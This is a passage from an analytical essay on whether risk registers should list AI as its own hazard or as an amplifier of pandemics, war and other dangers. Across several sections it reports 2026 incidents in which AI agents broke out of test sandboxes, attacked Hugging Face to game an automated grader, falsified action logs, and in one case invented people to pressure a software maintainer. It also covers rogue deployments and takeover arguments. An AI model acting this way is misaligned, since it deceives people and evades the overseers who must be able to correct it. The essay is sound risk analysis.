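Even so, the 8-point difference isn't quite Ord's measure. Some AI catastrophes might replace ones that would have happened anyway, for example if AI started a nuclear war that would otherwise have broken out a few years later. Total risk would then rise by less than 8 points. The forecasts are also conditional, so they may reflect other things that tend to accompany rapid progress. An expert who imagines fast-moving AI may also imagine hostile governments racing to build it, and that hostility would be dangerous even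 if the AI were not.

An earlier study by the institute gives some support to this worry. It brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI risk and asked what would change their minds. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in the 2024 interview published by Rodriguez and Harris that a long war between major powers by 2030 would be among the events that most affected the worried group's estimates. Such a war could lead governments to invest heavily in AI, including AI that makes biological weapons easier to produce. War would then amplify the risk from AI, and even the 0.1 points for "AI alone" in the worked example may have war as a second cause.

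### Risks that AI reduces

AI can also prevent catastrophes. One tournament team noted that AI might make a nuclear first strike either more or less feasible. The team also thought AI could help people design targeted biological weapons but might make countermeasures easier to develop, although producing enough vaccine would still take time.

Ord's formula gives the net effect, which can hide large harmful and protective effects that partly cancel out. Suppose that in the worked example the world could keep protective uses of AI, such as early detection of outbreaks, and eliminate all harmful ones. If total risk then fell to 0.8%, harmful uses would be adding 1.2 percentage points and protective uses removing 0.2. The net contribution would still be 1.0 point, but the safest world would have some AI in it, so the lowest level of AI would not give the lowest risk.

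Most of the benefits that forecasters expect from AI wouldn't appear in the worked example, which counts only catastrophes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, these benefits include over a million fewer deaths from certain diseases and a ten-year rise in life expectancy, which would be enormous gains.

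A share can also be negative if AI reduces a risk. If AI reduced the yearly risk of nuclear war from 0.5% to 0.4% in the worked example, AI's contribution to that hazard would be −0.1 points. Its overall contribution would fall from 1.0 point to 0.7, and a register that recorded only the overall figure would not show that AI had made nuclear war less likely.

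## The argument that AI is a hazard of its own

The worked example gave "AI alone" only a twentieth of the total risk. People who want AI to have its own entry think that row could be much larger. Their argument has four premises:

1. A capable AI may pursue goals that its makers did not intend.
2. It can choose among means, so blocking one route moves the danger elsewhere.
3. It can resist correction, which a virus or a flood can't do.
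4. It could end human control without a pandemic or a war.

The argument can succeed in either of two ways. If AI can end human control by itself, a risk register without an entry for AI omits that outcome. Even if AI only causes disasters that other entries cover, it may need its own entry, because precautions designed for those disasters might not stop AI from causing them.

*Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress*, published in *Science* in 2024, already listed an irreversible loss of human control separately from malicious use. But most of the real-world evidence that AI is a hazard of its own dates from 2026.

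### The incidents of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could attack computer systems, and had switched off some of their safeguards for the test.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company checked 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The models were told that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a contractor.

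Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar problem in its own tests, with 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (*Incident Report*, 2026). In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. On the day the report was published, OpenAI disclosed that two more of its models had escaped their tests, according to *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026).

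| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents got round the block | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Scale | About 700 agents joined the attack | 6 of 141,006 runs | 10 of 122 runs |
| How it ended | Hugging Face locked the agents out | Some runs ended by themselves and one model stopped; staff found out later | Staff ended the tests within an hour of an alert |
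| The organisation's own description | "Misaligned behavior" | Closer to an operational failure | Unsanctioned action, but no escape |

The rates are about one run in 23,500 at Anthropic and one in 12 at AISI, and neither is a good guide to how often AI misbehaves in ordinary use. AISI used a single difficult challenge, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. Anthropic's Mythos 5 broke the rules in 9 of its 43 runs of the challenge, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. The AISI runs were also not independent, because some agents found and used accounts that earlier ones had left behind.

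### Goals that developers did not intend

Developers train a model by rewarding it for results, and it can learn to earn the reward in a way they didn't want. The simulated robot hand that only appeared to grab a ball is a harmless example. OpenAI describes a more worrying one in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident. An agent in training had to recreate software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received the reward, so the training reinforced the cheating. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident.

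The attack on Hugging Face was also an attempt to cheat. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, studied about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They report that many agents had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed. These agents looked for ways to fool the automatic grader, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. Many acknowledged in their reasoning that this was out of bounds. One concluded: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

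A sceptic can reply that the agents were trying to pass a test, as OpenAI had told them to. They broke rules along the way, but that is very different from having ambitions of their own. Anthropic takes this view of its own incidents, in which it saw no evidence of a model pursuing a separate goal. AISI also concluded that its agents acted to complete their task.

This explains less of what happened at OpenAI. Some agents knowingly risked failing their own tasks so that other agents could learn how to cheat, though nobody had asked them to help one another. OpenAI thinks the cooperation came from training in which agents did better by working together. If so, training gave the agents an aim that their developers did not intend them to have in this test, which is enough to satisfy the premise.

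A catastrophe requires more, because an agent trying to pass a test has no obvious use for control over humanity. The usual answer is that money, computing power and access to other systems help with almost any goal, so an AI may seek them whatever its final goal is. Wijk and colleagues found something like this on a small scale. Of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour, 66 expressed interest in obtaining shared infrastructure or login credentials. This count comes from an AI model's classification, which the researchers had no time to check in detail. Even if the count is right, collecting passwords for a test falls far short of seeking power over people.

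There is also evidence that developers can change this behaviour. OpenAI found that models could become over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same test when they ran with the software and instructions the company uses in its products. This measure takes little effort, although OpenAI calls some of these experiments preliminary. The result is less reassuring about testing inside a company, where developers deliberately remove some protections from models whose abilities they don't yet know.

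### Blocking one route

Suppose a country faces three natural hazards with yearly chances of 3%, 2% and 1%. The total is 6%, ignoring the small chance of two in the same year, and preventing the most likely hazard would halve it.

Suppose instead that an AI is trying to cause a disaster and will make one attempt a year. It has three routes, with 3%, 2% and 1% chances of success, and it picks the best. The annual risk is 3%. Blocking the best route reduces the risk only to 2%, because the AI switches to the next one. Blocking either of the others leaves the risk at 3%.

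This creates the opposite of the double-counting problem. Blocking each route on its own would eliminate 33%, 0% and 0% of the risk, and these shares add up to far less than 100%. Three departments that each measured the benefit of blocking their own route could all report that AI was a minor problem, although removing the AI would eliminate the whole risk.

The Hugging Face incident shows a simple form of this switching. According to OpenAI, agents compromised an internal system in June. Its staff applied fixes on 5 and 6 July and resumed testing on 7 July. On 8 July, agents began using a different, previously unknown weakness to get out.

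But terrorists and hostile states also choose among methods of attack, and risk registers cover them without a single entry for all hostile actors. Britain could handle AI as it handles terrorism. The main difference is that a human group usually has only a few kinds of expertise, which limits how easily it can switch from, say, bombs to malware. A general-purpose AI may have fewer such limits, though it would still need access to whatever it planned to use.

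So the premise is a good reason to direct some of the effort at the AI itself, for example by restricting which systems it can reach, because one such restriction can make many routes harder at once. The premise is a weaker reason for a separate entry, since officials could write the same advice into several existing entries.

### Resisting correction

An AI could mislead the people trying to correct it, or copy itself to computers they don't control, whereas a river can't deceive the engineers building a flood wall.

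An AI that understood its developers' plans could prepare for a correction in advance. Viruses also mutate and escape vaccines, and bacteria become resistant to drugs, but neither can learn of a company's plans to make a vaccine or drug and prepare for it.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined how close AI had come to this. It looked at "rogue deployments", groups of agents that run without people's knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. In a related exercise, described in 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing an evil version of Claude and looking for ways to start a rogue deployment unnoticed.

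METR concluded that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them very hard to shut down. It expected such deployments to become considerably harder to shut down within months. The companies could withdraw from the exercise without public notice, and METR sometimes held back unflattering claims that it thought were neither solid nor especially relevant. These conditions seem more likely to have made the report too mild than too alarming.

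A few months later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents spent days on an unauthorised project. Even so, much of their behaviour doesn't look like resistance. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that waited, or told the other agents, when they found their stolen credentials no longer worked. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, which is hard to reconcile with a drive for self-preservation. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July and reports no difficulty in doing so.

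At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in altering the records of their actions, and about 7% falsified part of a record. Their reasoning was almost always about fooling the automatic grader or getting past automated security checks, and only rarely about deceiving people. But none of the agents tried to alert a human, even though many recognised that the attack was wrong.

The investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse it. They didn't catch the model lying but could not rule it out, which weakens these findings.

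AISI's worst case is stronger evidence of deception, because the target was a person. When someone publicly questioned the agent's code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. AISI could not be sure how far the agent believed it was in a fictional exercise, and the agent's behavior would be less worrying if it thought the maintainer was part of a game.

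Anthropic's three incidents are relevant here too, because each involved a different model:

- Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that it had reached a real company's systems and carried on.
- Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, then talked itself out of the idea. It took the date on the computers, 2026, as proof that the setting was fake.
- An internal research model, the newest, worked out that its target was real and stopped.

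Anthropic says this pattern is consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warns against concluding much from three isolated cases. The models faced different situations, and even the newest model went further than Anthropic wanted before it stopped. The pattern does show that a more capable AI is not necessarily harder to correct.

Shutting down an agent also doesn't undo what it has done. At OpenAI, some agents passed on their knowledge as their runs were ending. On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model used material left over from the earlier activity to regain high-level access to OpenAI's systems. None of these agents had to resist shutdown for the problem to continue.

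People were slow to act as well. On 27 June, OpenAI staff traced suspicious activity to one of these tests and decided they didn't need to stop it. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In 2026, then, human inattention hindered correction more than anything the agents did to prevent it.

### Losing control without another disaster

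The final premise is that people could lose control of their future without a pandemic, a war or a power failure. If every AI catastrophe were really one of these, the rest of the argument would not justify a separate entry for the outcome.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave the best-known version of the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which first circulated in 2021. Carlsmith divided it into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones had happened:

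| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build AI that makes plans, understands its situation and outperforms the best humans at important tasks | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| It is much harder to build a version that doesn't seek power in unintended ways than one that does but still looks attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
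| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%, half of Ord's figure for unaligned AI over a century. Carlsmith later raised his own estimate to more than 10%.

Dividing the argument into steps helps readers see where they disagree, but the total is very sensitive to small changes in the estimates. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five steps raises the total to 12%. The AI agents of 2026 make the first two steps look much more likely than they did in 2021, and if both were certain, the total would be about 10%. The Hugging Face incident is some evidence for the fourth step, though the damage was nowhere near $1 trillion. The fifth step has the least evidence, because no AI has come close to taking power from humanity.

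*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose control of their societies without any AI seizing power. Governments now depend on people to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, and companies depend on them as workers and customers, so these institutions have a reason to look after people. If AI did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, a government would lose much less by ignoring its citizens. Citizens would also find it harder to reverse this, because AI would be doing much of the policing, the administration and the writing that shapes public opinion.

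This account doesn't rely on the other three premises. People as a whole could lose their influence even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked. Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* quotes one of the paper's co-authors, who thinks humanity could lose power and go extinct either quickly, through a rogue AI, or gradually in this way. The co-author thinks such an outcome may be "more likely than not", though many experts would put the probability far lower.

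One objection is that people would have years to notice and could vote for something else. Retired people in many countries do little paid work, yet governments spend a great deal on them, partly because they vote, so economic usefulness is clearly not the only source of political power. Supporters can answer that voters may not want to stop, since each step would make services cheaper or better, and that a country that held back might fall behind its rivals. Which side is right depends on how well political rights survive when the people who hold them are no longer needed, and there are few close historical parallels.

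Britain would class gradual disempowerment as a chronic risk, like Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" risk, in which smaller AI harms build up. But gradual disempowerment would be hard to list under pandemics or war, so there is still a case for giving it a separate entry somewhere.

### RAND's extinction study

In 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a separate study from its assessment for the Department of Homeland Security. Michael Vermeer and two colleagues tested the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

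They examined three scenarios, as Vermeer explains in Scientific American:

| Scenario | Could it cause extinction? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Probably not | People are too numerous and too spread out, even if an AI launched every warhead |
| Pathogens | Plausibly | Disease could kill nearly everyone, but an AI would also have to reach communities that isolated themselves |
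| Deliberate changes to the climate (geoengineering) | Possibly | Ordinary warming would leave habitable places, but far more potent greenhouse gases might not |

The team also identified four things that an AI would need, and concluded that it would fail without all of them:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or factories
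- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to keep going after society had collapsed and people could no longer maintain it.

The 2026 incidents are evidence for only a small part of this list. AISI's agent tried to persuade a person and hide what it was doing, but it failed. No agent in the disclosures set out to kill anyone or took over a factory, and all the agents depended on computers that people kept running.

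Extinction is a very demanding test. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough for humanity to recover. Leaving fewer than 5,000 survivors would mean killing all but one person in every 1.6 million. A nuclear war that killed half of humanity would fall far short of extinction but would still be the worst event in history. The study's conclusion about nuclear weapons is therefore no reason for a register to ignore AI's effect on nuclear war.

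We also can't learn from the scenarios whether AI has its own route to catastrophe, because the team deliberately chose three hazards that were already on other lists. The study is much better evidence about how hard it would be to kill everyone with those three.

An AI also probably wouldn't need to aim for human extinction to cause it. People have wiped out many species unintentionally by taking over their habitat. An AI that controlled most of the world's resources and had no interest in people might do the same to them. Vermeer's claim that none of the team's three scenarios could happen by accident is reasonable, but it doesn't cover this one.

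Vermeer opposes halting AI development and recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on potent greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance and investment in AI safety. Most of these measures would be worth taking even without AI. But if an AI can switch to another way of causing a catastrophe, the first three would help less than they appear to, and protection would depend more on AI safety research.

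### Control first, the means later

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. Its main objection was that RAND should have considered an AI takeover before considering extinction. It argued that an AI wouldn't have to kill everyone to take control, and that once in control it could cause extinction by any means and at any speed.

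The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 of the Netherlands' 9 million people, or about one in 8,000. The country then surrendered, so taking over a country can require far less killing than destroying it.

The example supports the argument less than it appears to. Germany had an army in the Netherlands, and soldiers and officials who could then enforce its orders. An AI would need something equivalent. The Observatory suggests that it could manipulate public opinion, or steal money and hire people, which is possible but much harder to sustain across the whole world. The occupation also ended after five years, because Germany's enemies outside the Netherlands defeated Germany. No outside force could reverse a worldwide loss of control, but taking control everywhere would also be a much larger task than occupying one small country.

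The Observatory admits that its scenario is speculative and that calculations would do little to prove or disprove it. One reader objected that it had changed the question, since RAND had deliberately limited its study to ways of causing extinction. The reply was that losing control makes extinction easier, and that an AI in permanent control would not need to act quickly.

RAND's study addressed extinction, but there is no reason to limit a risk register to extinction. Under Bostrom's broader definition, a permanent loss of human control could be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived. RAND's result is a good reason to doubt confident predictions that AI will kill everyone, but it does little to justify leaving loss of control off a register.

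### A cyber incident or a loss of control?

The people who examined the 2026 incidents described them differently. OpenAI first called the attack on Hugging Face "an unprecedented cyber incident" and a month later wrote of misaligned behaviour. The security expert Schneier (2026) prefers "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, which suggests a wish granted in a way the wisher never wanted.

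The attack on Hugging Face meets only half of the definition of loss of control. The agents acted against their operators' wishes, since OpenAI had tried to keep them off the internet and many of them recognised that the attack was outside their task. But people could still stop them. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and locked them out. Nobody at OpenAI was controlling the agents for several days, but the company could have stopped them if it had understood what was happening.

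Anthropic's incidents are better classed as accidental failures, because its models mostly followed their instructions in an environment that people had set up wrongly. The runs in which Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and kept going are harder to excuse. AISI's worst case falls between the two companies' incidents, since AISI had allowed internet access but never expected an agent to use it to deceive strangers.

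The label "cyber attack" describes the harm in all three cases, and it was adequate for the emergency response, since Hugging Face contained the attack before it knew whose agents were responsible. But the label is less useful for prevention, because the remedies OpenAI and AISI chose, such as tighter network controls and constant monitoring of tests, are the responsibility of whoever runs the AI.

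Two members of the US Congress have treated the attack on Hugging Face as a question of control. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, they cited it when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. Developers would also have to report certain events, including any loss-of-control scenario, but only if these happened outside "structured testing". The attack began in a structured test, so the developer might not have had to report it. That exemption seems like a mistake, because tests have produced most of the early warnings.

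## The argument that AI mainly worsens other dangers

Many researchers think the best way to assess AI is through the pandemics, wars and breakdowns it makes more likely or more harmful. They would start with the power grid, the hospital or the nuclear arsenal rather than the AI model. They reason that a catastrophe needs both a hazard and something too weak to withstand it. AI already strengthens some hazards and weakens some defences, and people can study these effects now, without guessing what goals a future AI might have. By contrast, a law that lets a government shut down an AI model treats the model as the source of the danger.

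The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the effects that are easiest to study may not be the largest. The argument was also stronger before 2026, when most of the evidence for AI as a separate hazard was theoretical or came from laboratories.

### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

The first premise comes from research on ordinary disasters. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, apply it to threats to humanity's survival and write the risk as a product:

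existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

They use these terms much as disaster planners do, except that exposure is the point where a hazard meets a weakness in society. They accept that some hazards could end humanity however well people prepared, but argue that even a minor shock could start the collapse of a civilisation that is fragile enough. Their examples of fragility include a food supply that depends on a few staple crops, and security flaws in computer chips used worldwide.

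AI could change all three factors. If it raised each by 20%, the risk would rise by about 73% (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 ≈ 1.73). An official who looked only at the hazard would record an increase of only 20%. Nobody can measure the vulnerability of civilisation this precisely, so the formula is more useful for showing how causes combine than for calculating a risk.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses a similar formula from national security, threat × vulnerability × consequence, and also concludes that AI may affect all three terms. AI can help attackers do more, add complexity to systems that people already struggle to understand, and leave less time to respond.

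These formulas don't settle where AI belongs. Liu and colleagues place it under all three of their headings. They list it with nuclear power as a source of exposure, and among the new technologies that pose existential hazards. They also class misaligned AI as a vulnerability that people maintain on purpose. That is odd, because hardly anyone sets out to build AI with the wrong goals.

Avin, Wintle and colleagues, in *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, divide a catastrophe into three parts: a critical system fails, something spreads the failure around the world, and people fail to prevent or contain it. When a large asteroid hits, for example, the critical system is the food supply, the failure spreads through dust in the atmosphere, and prevention fails because nobody can deflect the asteroid. AI could contribute to each part by helping attackers disable a power grid, helping malware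 spread between countries, and filling the internet with false advice during the emergency.

This approach groups dangers by what they damage. Asteroids, supervolcanoes and nuclear war could all block sunlight, so a way to produce food without sunlight would help against all three. That supports the amplifier view, because a planner who protects the food supply doesn't need to know which disaster is coming. Even so, Avin and colleagues include "weaponised artificial intelligence" as a separate scenario among the eight that illustrate their scheme, alongside nuclear war and natural pandemics. They chose familiar examples and didn't mean the list to be complete.

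### Paths from existing AI

In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen asked whether AI could raise existential risk without ever matching human intelligence. They wrote in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and considered only AI that already existed or that developers clearly knew how to build. They answered with a diagram of causes and effects, which is simplified in the table.

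| What AI affects | How | Dangers that could grow |
|---|---|---|
| Relations between states | An arms race raises tension and diverts money and attention | Nuclear war, biological weapons, unsafe advanced AI |
| Governments and companies | Technology companies gain influence over the states that regulate them | Any danger that needs a political response |
| Governments and citizens | Surveillance becomes cheap and constant | A lasting repressive regime |
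| Public information | Recommendation systems spread false claims and deepen divisions | Pandemics, climate change, poor political decisions |
| Biology | Malicious users design pathogens | Engineered pandemics |
| Energy use | Training large models emits carbon dioxide | Climate change |

Relations between states looked the most important, because tension between them affected five of the six sources of risk in the diagram. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call this conclusion highly uncertain. The arrows don't indicate how strong each effect is, and a factor with one strong effect could matter more than a factor with five weak ones.

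The evidence is much stronger for the beginning of each path than for the end. Governments use AI for surveillance, and social media companies use it to choose what people see. In 2021 Facebook put pressure on the Australian government by restricting the country's news outlets on its site during a dispute over a proposed law. But no one has seen any of these paths lead to a global catastrophe, and some of the middle steps look weak. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, notes that AI now writes text about as persuasive as a person's, but judges that disinformation campaigns have probably had little effect on election results so far.

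By the figures available in 2022, AI's energy use also contributed little to climate change. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite an estimate of 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide for training one language model. Training a thousand such models would have added about a thousandth of one per cent to annual global emissions. The estimate is too low for current models, which are trained with far more computing power, but AI would still be one source of emissions among many.

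An effect also tends to weaken as it passes through a long causal chain. Suppose a severe pandemic has a 5% chance of becoming a global catastrophe if governments respond badly and a 1% chance if they respond well, and that AI-driven misinformation raises the chance of a bad response from 30% to 36%. The overall chance of catastrophe then rises from 2.2% to 2.44%. A 20% relative increase in bad responses thus produces a relative increase of about 11% in catastrophes, and each further step would usually shrink the effect again. But several effects on the same disaster can multiply, as in the formula of Liu and colleagues, so neither calculation is enough by itself.

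### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

Kasirzadeh is more concerned with how such harms interact. She contrasts two hypotheses. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, as when a superintelligent AI seizes the world's resources to pursue some goal. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller AI harms gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

Her example takes place in 2040, after several harms have built up:

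- Fake media and targeted propaganda have made it hard for people to agree on facts.
- Criminals have taken over household devices and use them to attack power grids and communications.
- Governments, including democratic ones, watch their citizens constantly, and many people censor themselves.
- Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the world economy has split into rival blocs.

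Attackers then use AI to bring down power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, and riots follow. Because people no longer trust what they hear, governments struggle to restore order. Faults in AI systems disrupt hospitals and communications. Each country is too busy with its own crisis to help the others, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

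Every step is possible, but the scenario depends heavily on the claim that nobody could recover. Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread worldwide, but not that the damage would be permanent, since most economies recovered. Connections can also help recovery. Spain used power from neighbouring areas to restart its grid in 2025, although a blackout across three continents would leave fewer neighbours able to supply power.

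A calculation supports the idea of accumulation. Suppose society has five safeguards, such as reliable news and stable banks, and each has a 10% chance of failing in a crisis. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.001%. If AI doubles each safeguard's chance of failing to 20%, the chance that all five fail rises to 0.032%, which is 32 times as high. If five departments each tracked one safeguard, each would record only a doubling of its own risk.

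Kasirzadeh's argument supports the view that AI does harm by weakening other things, but it is also a reason against listing AI only under existing risks, because someone has to look at the combined effect. Kasirzadeh wants regulators in different sectors to share data on how AI's effects are building up, and wants central oversight of the most advanced systems to guard against a decisive catastrophe.

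Bales sets out a similar argument in three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, these harms will make one another worse, and the result could be an existential catastrophe. Bales aims only to show that this is plausible enough to investigate. The argument assumes that no single actor comes to dominate the world, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that AI agents don't pursue innocent goals by radically unexpected means. The last assumption looks less safe now that OpenAI's agents have attacked another company to find out how an automatic grader worked. That attack was far from catastrophic, but it makes it harder to assume that all the risks are accumulative.

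The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, describes a survey of 272 specialists. According to PPC Land, they gave 18 of the 24 categories of AI risk at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more. Few people who study AI would accept that figure for a catastrophe on the scale of a nuclear war, so the categories probably overlap a great deal, or "catastrophic" covers much smaller disasters.

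Perhaps the best objection to the accumulative hypothesis is that it is too loose to support forecasts. Almost any bad news about AI could count as another step towards collapse, and Kasirzadeh doesn't say how much harm would be too much. She replies that a simpler model would miss real complexity, and that researchers should develop simulations and warning signs. This is a reasonable research plan, but it doesn't yet let an official estimate how likely collapse is. One possible test is whether similar shocks become harder to recover from. If hospitals took longer each year to restore services after cyber attacks of the same size, that would be some evidence that resilience was falling, whereas the hypothesis would look weaker if recovery became faster while AI use grew.

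### Climate change as a "threat multiplier"

Security officials already have a phrase for a danger that worsens other dangers. In 2007 Sherri Goodman, who led an advisory board of retired American military officers, proposed calling climate change a "threat multiplier", echoing "force multiplier", a military term for equipment that makes troops more effective. BuzzFeed News' *Meet The Woman Whose Two-Word Catchphrase Made the Military Care About Climate* explains a threat multiplier as something that "makes the powder keg bigger when conflict sparks". *Climate Change as a “Threat Multiplier”* (Goodman and Baudu, 2023) describes how the idea spread through military, political and academic circles in the United States and abroad.

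Busby (2020), in *It's Time We Think beyond "Threat Multiplier" to Address Climate and Security*, writes that people call climate change a "threat multiplier" to avoid suggesting that it causes conflict by itself. Calling AI an amplifier has the same appeal, because an official can accept that AI makes cyber attacks worse without taking a position on superintelligence. But Busby thinks research on climate and security has moved beyond the phrase, which only indicates that a link exists. A planner also needs to know where the link is strong and what would weaken it.

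AI resembles climate change in some respects. Both affect many hazards at once and cut across the responsibilities of government departments. The UN's hazard list leaves out both partly for this reason. Kasirzadeh compares AI harms to greenhouse gas emissions, which may each seem minor but add up to a serious change.

The comparison with climate change works less well for defence. People who use AI to attack a system search for gaps in its defences, whereas a storm doesn't search for gaps in a sea wall. An AI agent may also search without being told to, as OpenAI's agents did when they found a new way out of their test environment after staff had closed the first. This difference doesn't prove that AI is a separate hazard, because human attackers adapt too, but a fixed multiplier would be misleading. An estimate that AI doubles the chance of a successful attack could be wrong within months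 if defenders repaired their software or attackers changed their methods.

Climate change is also easier to measure than AI's influence. Scientists can track greenhouse gas concentrations and simulate the same heat wave with and without the extra warming. AI has no equivalent of global temperature, and nobody can reliably simulate what world politics would be like without AI.

Even climate change often gets its own entry in lists of catastrophic risks. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* has separate chapters on climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decision-making and asteroids. In the AI chapter, Garcia (2025) names the use of AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons as the most serious long-term risk. The report therefore lists AI separately, although the worst danger in that chapter is one that AI would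 amplify.

### Protective effects

AI could also reduce other dangers. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen expect it to be useful against many existential risks, including natural ones, but they deliberately didn't estimate whether its overall effect would be good or bad. Bales also sets the benefits aside to study the worst cases. Both choices are reasonable for finding dangers, but they mean that neither paper can show that AI increases total risk.

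It is uncertain whether AI would increase or reduce the risk from pandemics. Suppose AI makes the release of an engineered pathogen 50% more likely, but better detection and vaccines make each release a third less likely to become a catastrophe. The two effects cancel, because 1.5 × ⅔ = 1. If the defences improved any further, AI would reduce the risk.

Faster vaccine design might help less than it seems to, however. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of getting the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators didn't authorise the vaccine until December. Trials and manufacturing took most of the time in between. Someone who misused AI to design a pathogen wouldn't have to wait for a regulator. To keep up, defenders would need AI to speed up trials and manufacturing too, or to help scientists prepare vaccines before an outbreak.

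AI can help defenders monitor networks and detect intruders, but it can also help attackers design more complex cyber attacks. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen thought in 2022 that the balance favoured attackers, though they acknowledged that experts disagreed. The balance is clearer for asteroids and supervolcanoes, because AI doesn't make either more likely, so any improvement in detection or planning is probably a net gain.

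The same AI system can reduce one risk and increase another. Liu and colleagues give the example of AI surveillance, which could help catch someone engineering a pandemic but could also help a dictator find opponents. It could also reveal the location of hidden nuclear weapons, which might make a first strike more tempting. The amplifier approach has a practical advantage in such cases, because officials can record a reduction in risk under pandemics and an increase under nuclear war.

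### Electricity and the missing entry

A sceptic may ask why AI deserves this attention when electricity doesn't. Ord's measure counts how much risk would disappear without a given factor. By that measure, electricity would account for a large share of catastrophic risk, because modern weapons laboratories and the computers that run AI both need it. Yet nobody suggests recording electricity as an amplifier of pandemics. The Federation of American Scientists describes a school of thought that sees AI as a "normal" technology comparable to steam or electricity, and people who hold this view might reasonably want to treat AI the same way.

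The best reply is that electricity's contribution is already part of every estimate and is unlikely to change much next year, while AI's contribution is changing quickly and governments can still influence it. This is a good reason to track AI, though it might not apply once AI is as familiar as electricity. It also means that a planner learns very little from the word "amplifier" without knowing which hazard AI makes worse, how, and roughly by how much.

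A harder problem is that treating AI only as an amplifier leaves out dangers that wouldn't exist without it. If AI triples a 1% risk, the result is 3%, but tripling a risk of zero still gives zero. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen avoid this by including two such dangers in their diagram: advanced AI with the wrong goals, and a repressive regime that AI surveillance makes permanent. Neither these nor gradual disempowerment would fit easily in a national risk register alongside floods, pandemics and power failures.

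Someone who prefers the amplifier view could reply that the register needs more entries for outcomes, such as "permanent dictatorship", with AI surveillance among its causes. "Amplifier" would still fit that case, since dictatorships existed long before AI. It fits loss of control over AI much less well, because that outcome can't happen without AI.

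## What AI adds to biological risk

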